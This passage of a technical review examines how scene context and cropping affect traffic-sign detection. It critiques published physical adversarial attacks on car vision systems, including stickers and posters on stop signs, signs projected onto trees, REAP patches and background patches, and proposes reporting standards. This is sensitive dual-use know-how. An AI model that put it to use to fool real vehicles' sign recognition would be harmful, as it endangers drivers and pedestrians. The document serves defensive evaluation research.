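One way to measure what the surroundings reveal is to remove the sign and have a network predict where it was. Gupta, Subramanian and colleagues did this in *CueCAn* (2023) to find places on Asian roads where signs are missing. They used dashboard videos showing 20 types of sign with a visible cue in the road, such as a gap in the central reservation. A program erased the signs and filled the holes with matching scenery, and the network learned to mark those spots.

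A standard network reached a recall of 48%. CueCAn, which adds units that highlight breaks in the regular pattern of the road, reached 65%. When the researchers replaced each marked area with the rectangle around it, recall rose to 71% and 87%, respectively. But a rectangle covers more area than the shape inside it, which automatically raises recall, and the researchers don't report precision for this test. The networks may also have detected traces left by the erasing.

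Real missing signs were much harder to detect. The researchers combined 2,000 clips in which a sign was missing with 2,000 in which none was. The system had a precision of 37.5% and a recall of 50%. If the test clips kept that even mix, random guessing would have given a precision of about 50%. The surroundings probably carry information about where signs belong, but this system could not extract enough of it to be useful.

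Most of the cues are also some distance from the signs. Only two of the 20 sign types, bus-bay signs and obstacle markers, have their cue right beside them, so a crop that keeps only a narrow strip around the sign would lose nearly all the other cues.

### Detectors built to use the scene

When the sign is visible, context only has to add to what the sign provides. *YOLO-CCA* (Jiang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds two context modules to YOLOv7. The local module uses filters with gaps between the values they read, so they cover a wider area around each position. In the global module, the network selects four positions from the whole image and passes on their features. The researchers suggest that these could be junctions or schools. A transformer block then combines the results.

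They tested the detector on TT100K, a collection of Chinese street photographs, using 45 kinds of sign:

| Version | Parameters | Recall | mAP at an IoU of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7 | 36.5 million | 81.3% | 88.2 |
| With the transformer block only | 32.0 million | 85.2% | 89.8 |
| With the block and global context | 32.9 million | 86.2% | 90.3 |
| With the block and local context | 33.8 million | 88.1% | 91.6 |
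| With all three | 33.8 million | 88.0% | 92.1 |

The full gain is 3.9 points, of which the transformer block provides 1.6 without either context module. It is hard to say how much of the gain comes from context, because the transformer block can itself bring in information from distant parts of the image, and the local module may help partly by processing the sign at several scales. Masking the backgrounds would be a good test. If YOLO-CCA's lead over YOLOv7 disappeared on masked images, it would have come from the surroundings.

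On a second collection, CCTSDB2021, mAP rose only 1.0 point, to 86.9, and recall fell slightly. That collection sorts signs into three broad classes, so telling similar signs apart matters less. TT100K also contains many tiny signs. A sign 32 pixels wide in one of its 2,048-pixel photographs is 10 pixels wide at the detector's 640-pixel input.

An older detector, described in *Fast detection of multiple objects in traffic scenes* (Hu, Paisitkriangkrai and colleagues, 2015), shows how well a system can do with almost no context. It moved a small window across the image at many scales and scored each window separately. The window was 30 by 30 pixels and the sign inside it 20 by 20, leaving a margin of 25% of the sign's width on each side. The researchers say this border improves detection, but they cite earlier work for this, including work on pedestrians, and did not test their sign detector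 without the border.

On 300 German street photographs, the area under the precision-recall curve was 100% for prohibition signs, 98.0% for danger signs and 97.6% for mandatory signs. The signs were between 16 and 128 pixels wide, and the detector found nearly all of them without any information about junctions or the rest of the street.

### Signs projected onto a tree

A commercial product also seems to need little context. In *bAdvertisement*, Nassi, Shams and colleagues (2022) tested the Mobileye 630 PRO, a windscreen camera that alerts drivers to upcoming signs. They placed a projector 2.5 metres from a tree, projected traffic signs onto the leaves, and drove towards them at about 25 km/h. The device reported them as real signs. It also recognised signs in the wrong colours on a white screen. The researchers conclude that it classifies signs by shape and ignores colour and context.

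The experiment shows that the device can report a sign without a plausible surface behind it, but it is weaker evidence that the device doesn't use context. Nassi and colleagues do not say how many projections they tried on the tree. The car was on a closed road, so much of the scene may have looked normal even though the surface behind the sign was wrong. The car also drove right up to the projection, giving the camera a close view. As in the earlier log-odds example, a sign seen that clearly could pass the threshold without help from the scene. A better test would compare the distances at which the device first reports the same sign on a tree and on a pole.

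Road authorities design traffic signs so that drivers can identify them anywhere by colour, outline and symbol. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, who compared people with machine-learning methods on German road signs, note that people recognise most signs almost perfectly even in cut-out images. Context helps more when distance, blur or rain hides the design, and small objects in general lose the most when their surroundings are removed. This helps reconcile the evidence for and against context, since added context seems to help on TT100K's tiny signs but is unnecessary when the camera is close to a projected sign.

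Context can also count against a sign. Ordinary detectors get little chance to learn this, because their training photographs contain few or no projected signs. GhostBusters is an extra check that runs after a detector has found a sign. Four small networks each examine one property:

- The context network receives the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out.
- The surface network looks for unrealistic textures, such as leaves or bricks showing through the sign.
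- The light network examines the sign's brightness.
- The depth network uses the apparent motion between video frames, which differs for near and distant surfaces.

A final network combines the four results and classifies the sign as real or projected. The context network learned from about 20,700 road images with blanked centres. In some of them, the blanked area had contained a sign. Like CueCAn, the context network estimates whether a sign belongs in a particular place.

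Seven sign detectors accepted between 81% and 99.7% of projected signs without the four-network check, and less than 1% on average with it. The four networks together did better than any smaller combination, so the surroundings evidently helped. However, the test images came from the same collections as the training images, and the projections covered only nine surfaces. Results on other surfaces could be worse. A sign projected onto a blank roadside board might well pass the context check, and detecting the projection would then depend on the other three networks.

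### Margins in two-stage systems

In 2017 Lu and colleagues wrote that "no application requires classification of close cropped images of road signs". Some systems now come close to doing this. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) describes two-stage systems, in which a detector finds the signs and a separate classifier identifies each one from a crop. According to the paper, they are more accurate than one-stage systems but need more computation. (Unlike the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN, they crop the photograph itself.)

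The detector in such a system still receives the whole scene and can use the pole and the junction. The margin affects only the classifier, so no margin can recover a sign that the detector missed.

Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, built a system of this kind called Edge-TSR, which runs on a small computer in the car. YOLOv8 finds the signs, and the classifier ResNet-50 sorts them into 41 kinds. Before cropping, the software widens each box:

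dx = (x₂ − x₁) × p, rounded down

new left edge = max(0, x₁ − dx)

new right edge = min(W, x₂ + dx)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the left and right edges of the box, W is the width of the image, and p is the margin as a share of the box's width. The "max" and "min" keep the crop inside the image. The software does the same vertically, and p is always 0.20. With an accurate box, a sign 100 pixels wide produces a crop 140 pixels wide and fills 51% of the crop's area. The software then resizes the crop to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes the sign 160 pixels wide.

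Mishra and colleagues give two reasons for the margin. The margin shows the classifier the sign's mounting and immediate background, and any part of the sign that the box cut off. It also makes the classifier less sensitive to jitter, the small changes in a box's position from frame to frame.

The first reason applies to only a little context. A standard American stop sign is about 76 centimetres wide, so a 20% margin adds about 15 centimetres of street on each side, however far away the sign is. That includes part of the pole but not the junction.

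Some arithmetic supports the second reason. If the box around our 100-pixel sign is the right size but 15 pixels too far right, a tight crop loses 15% of the sign, while a crop with the 20% margin contains all of it. A box can also be too small. A box centred on the sign but only 71 pixels wide and high has an IoU of about 0.5, the usual minimum for a correct detection. The margin widens that crop to 99 pixels, almost the whole sign.

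Training can also make a system less sensitive to misplaced boxes. Hu and colleagues trained the detector on extra copies of the mandatory signs, which they had shifted by up to two pixels, shrunk by up to a fifth, rotated slightly or mirrored. The score for these signs rose from 86.9% to 97.6%. The copies also gave the detector more examples, so tolerance to misplacement may not explain the whole gain.

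In Edge-TSR, Mishra and colleagues compare classifiers and test how often the detector needs to run, but they keep the margin at 20% and so don't measure the effect of changing it. Their results show that the detector can be the bigger problem. Its mAP fell from 73.1 in dense city traffic to 56.6 on unlit rural roads, while the precision of the labels fell only from 75.2% to 68.1%.

### A comparison of margins on vehicles

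Gawroński and Czajewski (2026), in *Accurate Localization of Road Traffic Objects on the Road Plane*, did compare margins, though for vehicles and for a different task. YOLO26 finds the vehicles in images from roadside cameras. A second network receives a crop of each vehicle and predicts the four corners of its base on the road, from which the software calculates the vehicle's position. These are the average errors:

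| Margin | Error in the vehicle's centre | Error in the corners |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9.99 pixels | 17.77 pixels |
| 5% | 9.35 pixels | 15.13 pixels |
| 10% | 9.17 pixels | 13.79 pixels |
| 15% | 9.36 pixels | 13.72 pixels |
| 25% | 10.09 pixels | 14.92 pixels |
| 40% | 11.49 pixels | 19.08 pixels |

Margins of 10% to 15% did best, and a margin of 40% did worse than no margin. The researchers explain that shadows, wheels and the road surface just outside the box help locate the vehicle's base, while a wide margin adds irrelevant background and makes the vehicle smaller in the crop.

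These figures should not be applied directly to traffic signs. A vehicle's shadow helps locate its base, but the road under a speed-limit sign does not help distinguish a 40 from a 60. Gawroński and Czajewski also do not say whether a 10% margin means 10% on each side or in total, or whether they retrained the second network for each margin. If they trained it on only one margin, that margin would have had an advantage. The general pattern that a little background helps and a lot hurts is more likely to carry over than the exact percentages.

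With a wide margin, a classifier may also learn to recognise the background instead of the object. *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026) tested classifiers trained on farm photographs using patches that showed mostly background. On one collection of weeds and crops, average accuracy was 92.2% on the full images and 91.1% on the patches. On another it fell from 93.4% to 70.2%, and on the rest it fell much further. A sign classifier with a wide margin could learn that one speed limit usually appears in front of trees and another in front of buildings, and would then make more mistakes in a new town.

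### Tiles and zooming

A margin that suits a classifier is usually too narrow for a detector. With a margin of 20% of the sign's width on each side, the sign fills 71% of the crop's width, a larger share than most objects fill in a detector's training images. In the five-version test, the sign fills 30% of the window's width, which corresponds to a margin of 117% on each side.

Looser crops of this kind can raise the detection rate because they keep more of the photograph's resolution. *Traffic Sign Detection and Recognition for Autonomous Driving in Virtual Simulation Environment* (2019) used images of 3,200 by 1,800 pixels, with signs about 50 pixels wide. The researchers detected no signs when they used the whole images, and attributed this to the signs' small relative size. They then switched to random crops of 400 by 400 pixels, which raises a sign's relative scale from 0.02 to 0.125,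 close to the COCO median of 0.106. A sign in the middle of such a crop also keeps 175 pixels of surroundings on each side, or three and a half times its own width.

Random crops are a poor choice in actual use, because they can miss a sign or cut it in half. Overlapping tiles avoid this by covering the whole image in a regular grid. The software runs the detector on each tile, converts the boxes back to positions in the full photograph, and removes duplicates with non-maximum suppression. To keep every sign whole in at least one tile, with some background around it, the overlap has to be at least:

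overlap = width of the largest sign + 2 × margin

For signs up to 100 pixels wide and a margin of 20 pixels on each side, the tiles must overlap by 140 pixels. Covering our 4,032 × 3,024 photograph with 640-pixel tiles takes eight columns and six rows, so the detector has to run 48 times instead of once. But a 100-pixel sign keeps its full width, whereas it would shrink to 16 pixels if the whole photograph were scaled down to a 640-pixel input. Signs too large for the overlap may be split between tiles, so the software should also run the detector on the whole photograph.

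Lee and Kim found a faster arrangement based on where signs appear. From a moving car, distant signs are usually near the middle of the image, and close signs are large and nearer the edges. Lee and Kim therefore ran one detector on the middle of the image at full resolution and another on the whole image at half size. Recall was 0.610, compared with 0.606 for a single detector on the full-resolution image, and the time per image fell from 127 to 79 milliseconds. But precision fell from 0.913 to 0.841, which means about twice as many false reports for each correct one. Every extra crop can add false reports, so testers who use tiles should measure precision as well as the detection rate.

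Vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, can also gain detail from cropping. Some can enlarge part of a photograph before they answer. If the model also keeps the original photograph, it can use both the enlarged sign and the scene around it, unlike a detector that receives only the crop. Someone comparing full scenes with crops should switch zooming off or record when the model uses it, because the "full scene" condition may otherwise include a crop.

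### How to choose a margin

The systems described so far use margins ranging from about 8% on each side in R-CNN to 25% in Hu and colleagues' detector, but none of these choices comes with a measured comparison on traffic signs. It is safer to test several margins on the system in question:

1. Divide the photographs by location into training, validation and test sets, so that the same sign never appears in two of them.
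2. Run the detector and crop around its own boxes. Hand-drawn boxes are too accurate to show how much the margin helps with jitter.
3. Train a separate classifier for each margin, for example 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40% on each side.
4. Test each classifier on the validation set with the margin it was trained on.
5. Choose the narrowest margin that does about as well as the best one.
6. Measure the final accuracy once, on the test set.

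The margin has to be the same in training and use because cropping changes a network's features even when the object stays the same. *Object-Centric Cropping for Visual Few-Shot Classification* (2025) measured this in CLIP, a network that represents images and text as lists of numbers. Tighter crops made the features of images in the same class more alike, which should make learning easier, but they also moved each class's average away from its average for uncropped images. A classifier trained on one kind of crop may therefore misclassify images cropped differently.

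Small differences between margins are often due to chance. Suppose a classifier with a 20% margin labels 470 of 500 validation signs correctly and one with a 10% margin labels 465. If 15 signs are correct only at 20% and 10 only at 10%, the sign test gives a p-value of 0.42, so there is no good reason to prefer the wider margin.

Another useful check is to cover the sign in each crop with a plain square and run the classifier again. If the classifier still gives the right label much more often than chance, it has learned to use the background. The square should take up the same share of every crop, so that its size doesn't reveal the label.

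Small signs need a separate comparison, because a good average over mostly large signs can hide poor results on small ones. They may well need a wider margin, since a two-pixel error in the box is 2% of the width of a 100-pixel sign but 13% of a 15-pixel one. A wider margin also loses little detail on a small sign, because the software has to enlarge the crop anyway. If small signs do better with more background, the software can use a margin of, say, 20% of the width or 5 pixels, whichever is larger. The tester should also count the signs that never reach the classifier. Edge-TSR discards every box less than 15 pixels wide or high, and leaving those signs out of the accuracy figure would make the system look better at long range than it is.

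## Testing perturbed signs: in the scene or cropped

When a detector misses an altered stop sign, the alteration may have caused the miss, or the detector might have missed the clean sign too. Cropping can lower the detection rate for clean signs, and it can also make the alteration stronger or weaker. The result of comparing perturbed scenes with perturbed crops therefore depends heavily on how the tester sets up the comparison.

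### Order, area and counting

If a tester perturbs the full photograph and then crops it, the sign has the same perturbation in both images, so any difference in detection rate comes from the crop. If the tester instead crops the clean photograph and then computes a new perturbation for the crop, the difference may come from both the cropping and the change in perturbation.

Cropping makes the sign in our road photograph about forty times as wide, and the pattern on it grows by the same factor. So a perturbation that works at one of these sizes may do nothing at the other.

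The effect of cropping also depends on which part of the image is perturbed. Stickers placed on a sign change only the sign, but software can change every pixel in a photograph, including the sky and the road. A perturbation spread over the whole scene may hide the sign partly by altering its surroundings, and cropping removes that part of the attack along with the context.

Testers also have to decide which signs to count. The usual attack success rate leaves out signs that the detector misses anyway:

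attack success rate = signs found when clean but missed when perturbed ÷ signs found when clean

Suppose a detector finds 30 of 100 clean signs. After someone perturbs all 100, it finds only 10, all from the original 30. The detector misses 90% of the perturbed signs, but the attack's success rate is only 67%, because it hid 20 of the 30 signs the detector had found.

### The perturbed images of July 2017

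In their July study, Lu and colleagues used three methods to compute perturbations that would make YOLO detect nothing. The fast sign method changes the pixels in one large step, and the iterative method takes 20 smaller steps. L-BFGS, named after an optimisation algorithm, searches for a small change that still prevents detection. They perturbed the whole photograph for the scene tests, but for the crop tests they cut out the clean sign first and then computed a new perturbation.

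These are the results for the first 100 photographs. The losses are relative to the clean rate for the same kind of image:

| Perturbation | Full scene | Tight crop | Loss in scenes | Loss in crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 11% | – | – |
| Fast sign | 8% | 0% | 73% | 100% |
| Iterative | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| L-BFGS | 6% | 3% | 80% | 73% |

Lu and colleagues write that adding the perturbation after cropping "results in a stronger attack than adding it before", because the perturbation then concentrates on the sign. The detection rates alone can't confirm this, since the rate was already much lower on clean crops. The relative losses account for this difference, and they support the claim for only one of the three methods, fast sign.

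Even there, the evidence is thin. If the fast sign method had hidden the same share of crops as of scenes, the detector would have found about three of the 11 crops, and it found none. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions in small samples, gives a p-value of 0.08. For L-BFGS, the difference in the other direction comes down to a single sign. If the detector had found two perturbed crops instead of three, the loss would have been 82%, slightly more than in the scenes. (Both calculations assume that the detector found no perturbed sign that it had missed when clean.)

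The study also doesn't test the claim as worded. The researchers never cropped a scene after perturbing it, and they perturbed the entire image in both conditions. In the scenes, this let them alter the sign's surroundings as well as the sign, so they could change more of the image than an attacker who alters only a real sign. To test whether concentrating on the sign helps, they needed to perturb only the sign's pixels within the scene.

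### When a rate cannot fall any further

The iterative method reduced the detection rate to zero on both scenes and crops. The rate can't go any lower, so the method may have been equally strong on both or far stronger on one. This floor effect hides differences between any attacks that reach zero.

The floor also distorts comparisons in percentage points. The fast sign method lowered the detection rate by 22 points in the scenes and by 11 in the crops, but 11 points was the largest drop possible in the crops, so the difference doesn't show that the method was only half as effective on them.

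Low scores on clean crops create a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose a clean sign scores 0.60 in the scene and 0.35 in the crop, and a perturbation lowers the log-odds of each by 0.8, reducing the scores to 0.40 and 0.19. At a threshold of 0.25, the detector still finds the sign in the scene but misses it in the crop. An attack with the same effect on both can therefore look stronger on crops because cropping had already brought the clean scores closer to the threshold.

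A tester can avoid both problems by recording each sign's best score, even if it is below the threshold, and by including perturbations weak enough to leave some signs detectable. Lu and colleagues tried weaker perturbations but report only that these were even less effective in the physical world.

### Perturbed signs on paper

The researchers also printed the perturbed crops and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, as they had done with the clean ones. To measure how many attacks failed on paper, they used the destruction rate:

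destruction rate = signs found when clean, missed when perturbed and found again after printing ÷ signs found when clean and missed when perturbed

| Perturbation | Found at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | – | 28% | – |
| Fast sign | 57% | 78% | 29% | 82% |
| Iterative | 29% | 32% | 27% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 51% | 33% | 93% |

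Under the fast sign attack, detection rose from 0% for the image files to 57% on paper, but detection of the clean crops also rose, from 11% to 65%. Much of the recovery must therefore come from whatever made prints easier to detect in general, rather than from printing destroying the attack.

The published destruction rates contain more information than they seem to. Most of them are impossible if the denominator comes from the 11 clean crops that the detector found as image files. All of them correspond to whole numbers of signs if the denominator is instead the number of clean prints found at the same distance. For example, 51 of 65 is 78%. If that is how the researchers calculated them, we can work out how many signs the detector found in only one of the two versions:

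| Perturbation | Only clean, 0.5 m | Only perturbed, 0.5 m | Only clean, 1.5 m | Only perturbed, 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast sign | 14 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Iterative | 44 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| L-BFGS | 32 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

At half a metre, the iterative and L-BFGS perturbations hid far more signs than chance could explain. The effect of the fast sign method is uncertain, with a p-value of 0.12 on the sign test. At 1.5 metres, none of the perturbations had a clear effect. L-BFGS revealed more signs than it hid, by 7 to 2, but the p-value is 0.18. These results support the study's main argument that a perturbation stops working when the camera moves away and the fine pattern blurs.

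Distance doesn't weaken every pattern, however. For the last 30 photographs, the researchers computed perturbations against their traffic-sign classifier instead of against YOLO. This produced coarser patterns, which they then tested on YOLO. When the crops were image files, YOLO found 14% of the clean ones, 3% of those perturbed with L-BFGS and 0% of those perturbed with the fast sign or iterative method. When they were printed, it found 47% of the fast sign prints at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, where it found 30% of the clean prints. The destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% at 1.5 metres, though the 22% is probably two signs out of nine.

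When the researchers drove towards the printed signs, YOLO mostly detected the perturbed ones too. It mislabelled one of them as a sports ball in two frames.

### Can a cropped sign stand in for the road?

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues got very different results in the same year by testing a classifier on crops (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). They confined their perturbations to the surface of the sign. They photographed the signs from up to 40 feet (12 metres) away, cropped each photograph by hand, resized the crop and gave it to the classifier. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier had labelled a clean sign correctly from the same distance and angle.

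With a poster covering the whole stop sign, the classifier labeled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in every test, including video from a moving car. With black and white stickers, it did so in all the stationary photographs and 84.8% of the video frames. *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers* (2021) reproduced the sticker result, with a success rate of 95.6% for the same kind of attack on the same classifier.

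In October 2017, Lu and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the other group's photographs and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu and colleagues argued that classifying cropped signs was a poor model of detection, partly because detectors place their boxes loosely and can use context. They added that cropping to the sign and resizing removes most of the variation in distance and angle. The classifiers took images of only 32 by 32 pixels, so an attacker may have to change fewer pixels than with YOLO.

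The experiment was narrower than this argument because it used stickers designed to fool a classifier. Their failure on detectors showed only that these particular patterns did not carry over, and Lu and colleagues said explicitly that they were not claiming detectors were safe.

Eykholt and colleagues repeated the sticker test with loose, random crops that contained at least most of the sign. The share of images given the attacker's chosen label fell from 100% to 70% for one classifier and from 80% to 60% for another, but the classifiers still gave a wrong label in 90% and 100% of cases, respectively. With loose crops, it was apparently harder for the attacker to control the label than to prevent the correct one. However, the researchers don't report accuracy on clean signs in these crops, so the cropping itself may have caused some of the errors.

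### The 2018 reply

The group then attacked a detector directly. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) designed posters and stickers to make YOLOv2 miss a stop sign. They filmed the sign from 30 feet (9 metres) away until it left the picture, and ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector reported no stop sign:

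| Detector and setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

These percentages count every miss, whether or not the perturbation caused it, and the paper gives no matching figures for a clean sign. Wang, Luo and colleagues found in 2023 that YOLOv2 recognised a clean stop sign in every frame within 10 metres, so the perturbation probably caused most of YOLOv2's misses here. This is less certain for the last frames, which showed only part of the sign.

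The two detectors also used different thresholds, 0.1 for YOLOv2 and 0.8 for Faster R-CNN, so a stop sign with a score of 0.7 would count as detected by YOLOv2 but not by Faster R-CNN. The higher threshold should have made it easier to hide signs from Faster R-CNN, but the attack did much worse on it outdoors.

By December 2017, Lu's own group had produced physical signs that fool a detector, so the October claim that nobody had shown one was out of date. But the objection to using crops was still sound. Eykholt and colleagues had to change their method to attack a detector, and their early attempts failed when the sign moved to another part of the image. They solved this by varying the sign's position and rotation while computing the pattern. A hand-cropped sign never moves within the image, so they would not have found the problem by testing on crops.

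The objection's claim about context remains unproven. Eykholt and colleagues suggest that their early patterns failed because a detector uses contextual information. They also point out that a sign in a new position falls into different grid cells, which could cause the same failure even if the background had no effect. Masking the surroundings while keeping the sign and its perturbation in place would distinguish the two explanations, but neither group did this.

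### Patches on thousands of real signs

A few videos of one sign can show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would work. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a benchmark of 14,651 real traffic signs in street photographs. Its software draws a patch onto a sign, matching the sign's angle and lighting. The rest of the scene stays unchanged, so the detector has all the original context and the attacker controls only part of the sign.

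The researchers computed one patch for each kind of sign, using five photographs, and tested it on the others. These are the shares of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled:

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 18.5% | 14.1% |
| 25 × 25 cm | 15.4% | 33.7% | 32.0% |
| 25 × 51 cm | 22.4% | 42.7% | 35.4% |
| Two of 25 × 51 cm | 50.0% | 72.8% | 62.8% |

The largest patches are about the size of the stickers in earlier stop-sign tests, which helps explain those tests' high success rates. A single small patch caused far fewer misses, although an attacker with more than five photographs might do better.

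In a simpler version of the benchmark, which groups signs into 11 shapes, Faster R-CNN missed 50.5% of signs with a small patch and 20.2% without one. The attack success rate was lower, at 39.2%, because it excludes signs the detector missed even without a patch.

It also shows how much an artificial scene can exaggerate an attack's success. When the researchers pasted a drawn sign at a random position in a photograph, as many earlier studies had done, the small patch's success rate rose from 39.2% to 73.1%. Lighting accounted for part of the difference. Without the lighting adjustment, patches on real signs were 14 points more successful against Faster R-CNN and 23 points more successful against YOLOF. All these tests used full scenes, so keeping the background is not enough to make a test realistic.

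Training on patched signs greatly reduced the effect of the small patch, but DINO then missed more of the clean signs (9.4%) than of those with a small patch (1.8%). Hingun and colleagues suspect that the model had overfitted to the patches. Results for the perturbed signs alone would not have revealed this problem.

### Cars that remember a sign

Commercial cars add another step between the detector and the driver. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sticker attacks on four recent car models, using stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. It tested each of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times. The car recognised the sign all three times in 28 combinations and missed it all three times in the other two. Both successful attacks were on stop signs and the same car, and one used the method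 of Eykholt and colleagues.

Three runs are too few to establish that an attack always works, since the Wilson interval for three successes out of three extends down to 44%. The researchers also drove at only 5 mph, which gave each car much more time to spot the sign than it would have in traffic.

Three of the four cars remembered a sign once they had detected it. When the researchers showed a sign for one second and then hid it for a minute, these cars still reacted to it as they drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed all the way along the approach. If it succeeds with a probability of 80% in each of five one-second stretches, and the stretches are independent, its overall chance is 0.8⁵, or 33%. (They are probably not independent, since a sticker that works in one second is likely to work in the next, so the real chance may be higher.)

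Memory for stop signs does not explain the results on its own, because the car that was fooled had it and no attack worked on the only car without it.

For an attack that makes a car see a sign that isn't there, memory helps the attacker, because a single false detection is enough. If the chance of a false detection is 20% in each of the five stretches, the overall chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. This may be one reason for the high success rate in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where two commercial systems reported false signs in 97% of tests. That figure doesn't conflict with the 28 failures out of 30, because the two measure different things.

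Wang and colleagues also measured how often YOLOv2 itself missed a stop sign with the stickers from 2018. The average over all distances was 56.8%, which sounds like a fairly effective attack. The last column shows how often YOLOv2 missed a clean sign in the separate 2023 recordings by Wang, Luo and colleagues:

| Distance | Missed with stickers | Missed when clean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 0% |
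| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 28.7% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |

The recordings come from different experiments, so the difference between the columns is only approximate. But beyond 10 metres, the stickers don't seem to have made the detector fail more often than it normally does. Most of the 56.8% average may reflect YOLOv2's difficulty with distant signs. An average over distances can therefore be badly misleading without a clean baseline.

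### Newer tests of the same question

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) builds a three-dimensional model of a real scene from photographs, attaches a fixed patch to an object in it, and generates images from many distances and angles, so researchers can vary the viewpoint without returning to the road. In seven real scenes, the attack success rates agreed with those from photographs of physical patches by 99.3%, compared with 93.5% for patches pasted flat onto images. The flat patches were most misleading in close views from the side, where their success rate was high but the physical patch almost never worked.

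Yuan and Zhang then tested patches in 87 other scenes. An attack that succeeded from its original viewpoint often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. Lu and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017, although researchers have since designed many patches to survive changes in viewpoint.

Researchers still run tests on cropped signs. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) criticizes the continued practice of developing many attacks on image classifiers and only afterwards adapting them to traffic signs. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026), four ordinary classifiers were tested on images of single German signs. They were 96% to 99% accurate on clean signs and 50% to 67% accurate on signs with computed patches. These figures are useful for assessing the classifier in a two-stage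 system, but they don't show whether the detector would have found the sign.

### What to report

A reader can judge a test on perturbed signs only if the report includes the following:

1. **The order of the steps.** State whether the crop contains the same perturbation as the scene or a newly computed one. Ideally, test both.
2. **The area changed.** State whether the perturbation covers the whole image, the whole sign or part of it, and give the size of any physical patch.
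3. **The models.** Name the model used to compute the perturbation and the one used to test it, with the input size of each.
4. **The rule for a detection.** Give the confidence threshold and the required IoU, and say whether a wrong label counts as a miss.
5. **Clean results under the same conditions.** For scenes and crops separately, count the signs found in both versions, only when clean, only when perturbed, and in neither.
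6. **Scores below the threshold.** These show whether an attack barely hid a sign or removed all trace of it, and they reduce the floor effect.
7. **A harmless patch of the same size.** Any sticker covers part of the object. In tests on everyday objects, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, measured an average mAP of 50.5 with plain white patches and 28.3 with their adversarial ones. An older adversarial pattern reached 42.7, less than 8 points below plain white.
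8. **A version with the background masked.** Keep the sign, its size and its perturbation the same. Without this version, a difference between scene and crop can't be attributed to context.
9. **Results by distance and angle.** Give the number of signs, videos and runs as well as the number of frames, because neighbouring frames of one sign are not independent.
10. **What happens after detection.** If the system combines frames or remembers signs, report whether it reacted correctly on each approach, not only the share of frames in which it saw the sign.

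## Perturbations in the background, and training detectors to rely on it less

The background can mislead a detector as well as help it. If a road helps the detector find a distant stop sign, changing something beside the road may make the detector miss the sign, even though the sign itself is unchanged. A tight crop would remove that change, so cropping could raise the detection rate under this kind of attack.

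### A patch in the corner

Saha and colleagues tested such an attack on YOLOv2 with PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs of 20 kinds of object. They pasted a 100 by 100 pixel patch near the top-left corner of each 416 by 416 pixel image, covering 5.8% of the image. For each kind of object, they computed one patch on half of the photographs and tested it on the other half. They left out every photograph in which the patch overlapped an object it was meant to hide.

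The patches lowered mAP from 76.85 to 56.24. AP fell from 79 to 30 for aeroplanes and from 88 to 42 for trains, but hardly changed for dining tables. It also fell from 81 to 44 for cats, which appear almost anywhere, so typical backgrounds, such as the sky behind aeroplanes and the tracks under trains, may not explain which classes fell most. On KITTI, a collection of street scenes recorded from a car, AP fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

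A patch could also lower mAP by attracting false positives, so the researchers ignored any that overlapped it. The attack was designed to lower the probability of the correct label, not the probability that a box contains an object, so a "hidden" train may still have had a box with a wrong label or a low score. These mAP figures include boxes with scores as low as 0.005, so they don't show how many objects fell below the usual threshold of 0.25. The drop in detection rate at that threshold could well be larger.

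In a separate experiment, the researchers computed a new patch for every photograph and compared it with three harmless ones:

| What covers the corner | mAP |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.04 |
| White square | 76.33 |
| Random noise | 76.20 |
| Ordinary object that doesn't belong in the scene | 75.93 |
| Computed patch | 55.42 |

Each control rules out a simpler explanation for the drop in detection. The white square hides the same part of the scene as the computed patch, so the drop doesn't come from covering useful background. The noise shows that an unnatural texture isn't enough to cause it, and the ordinary object shows the same for an out-of-place object. The only remaining explanation is the particular pattern of the computed patch.

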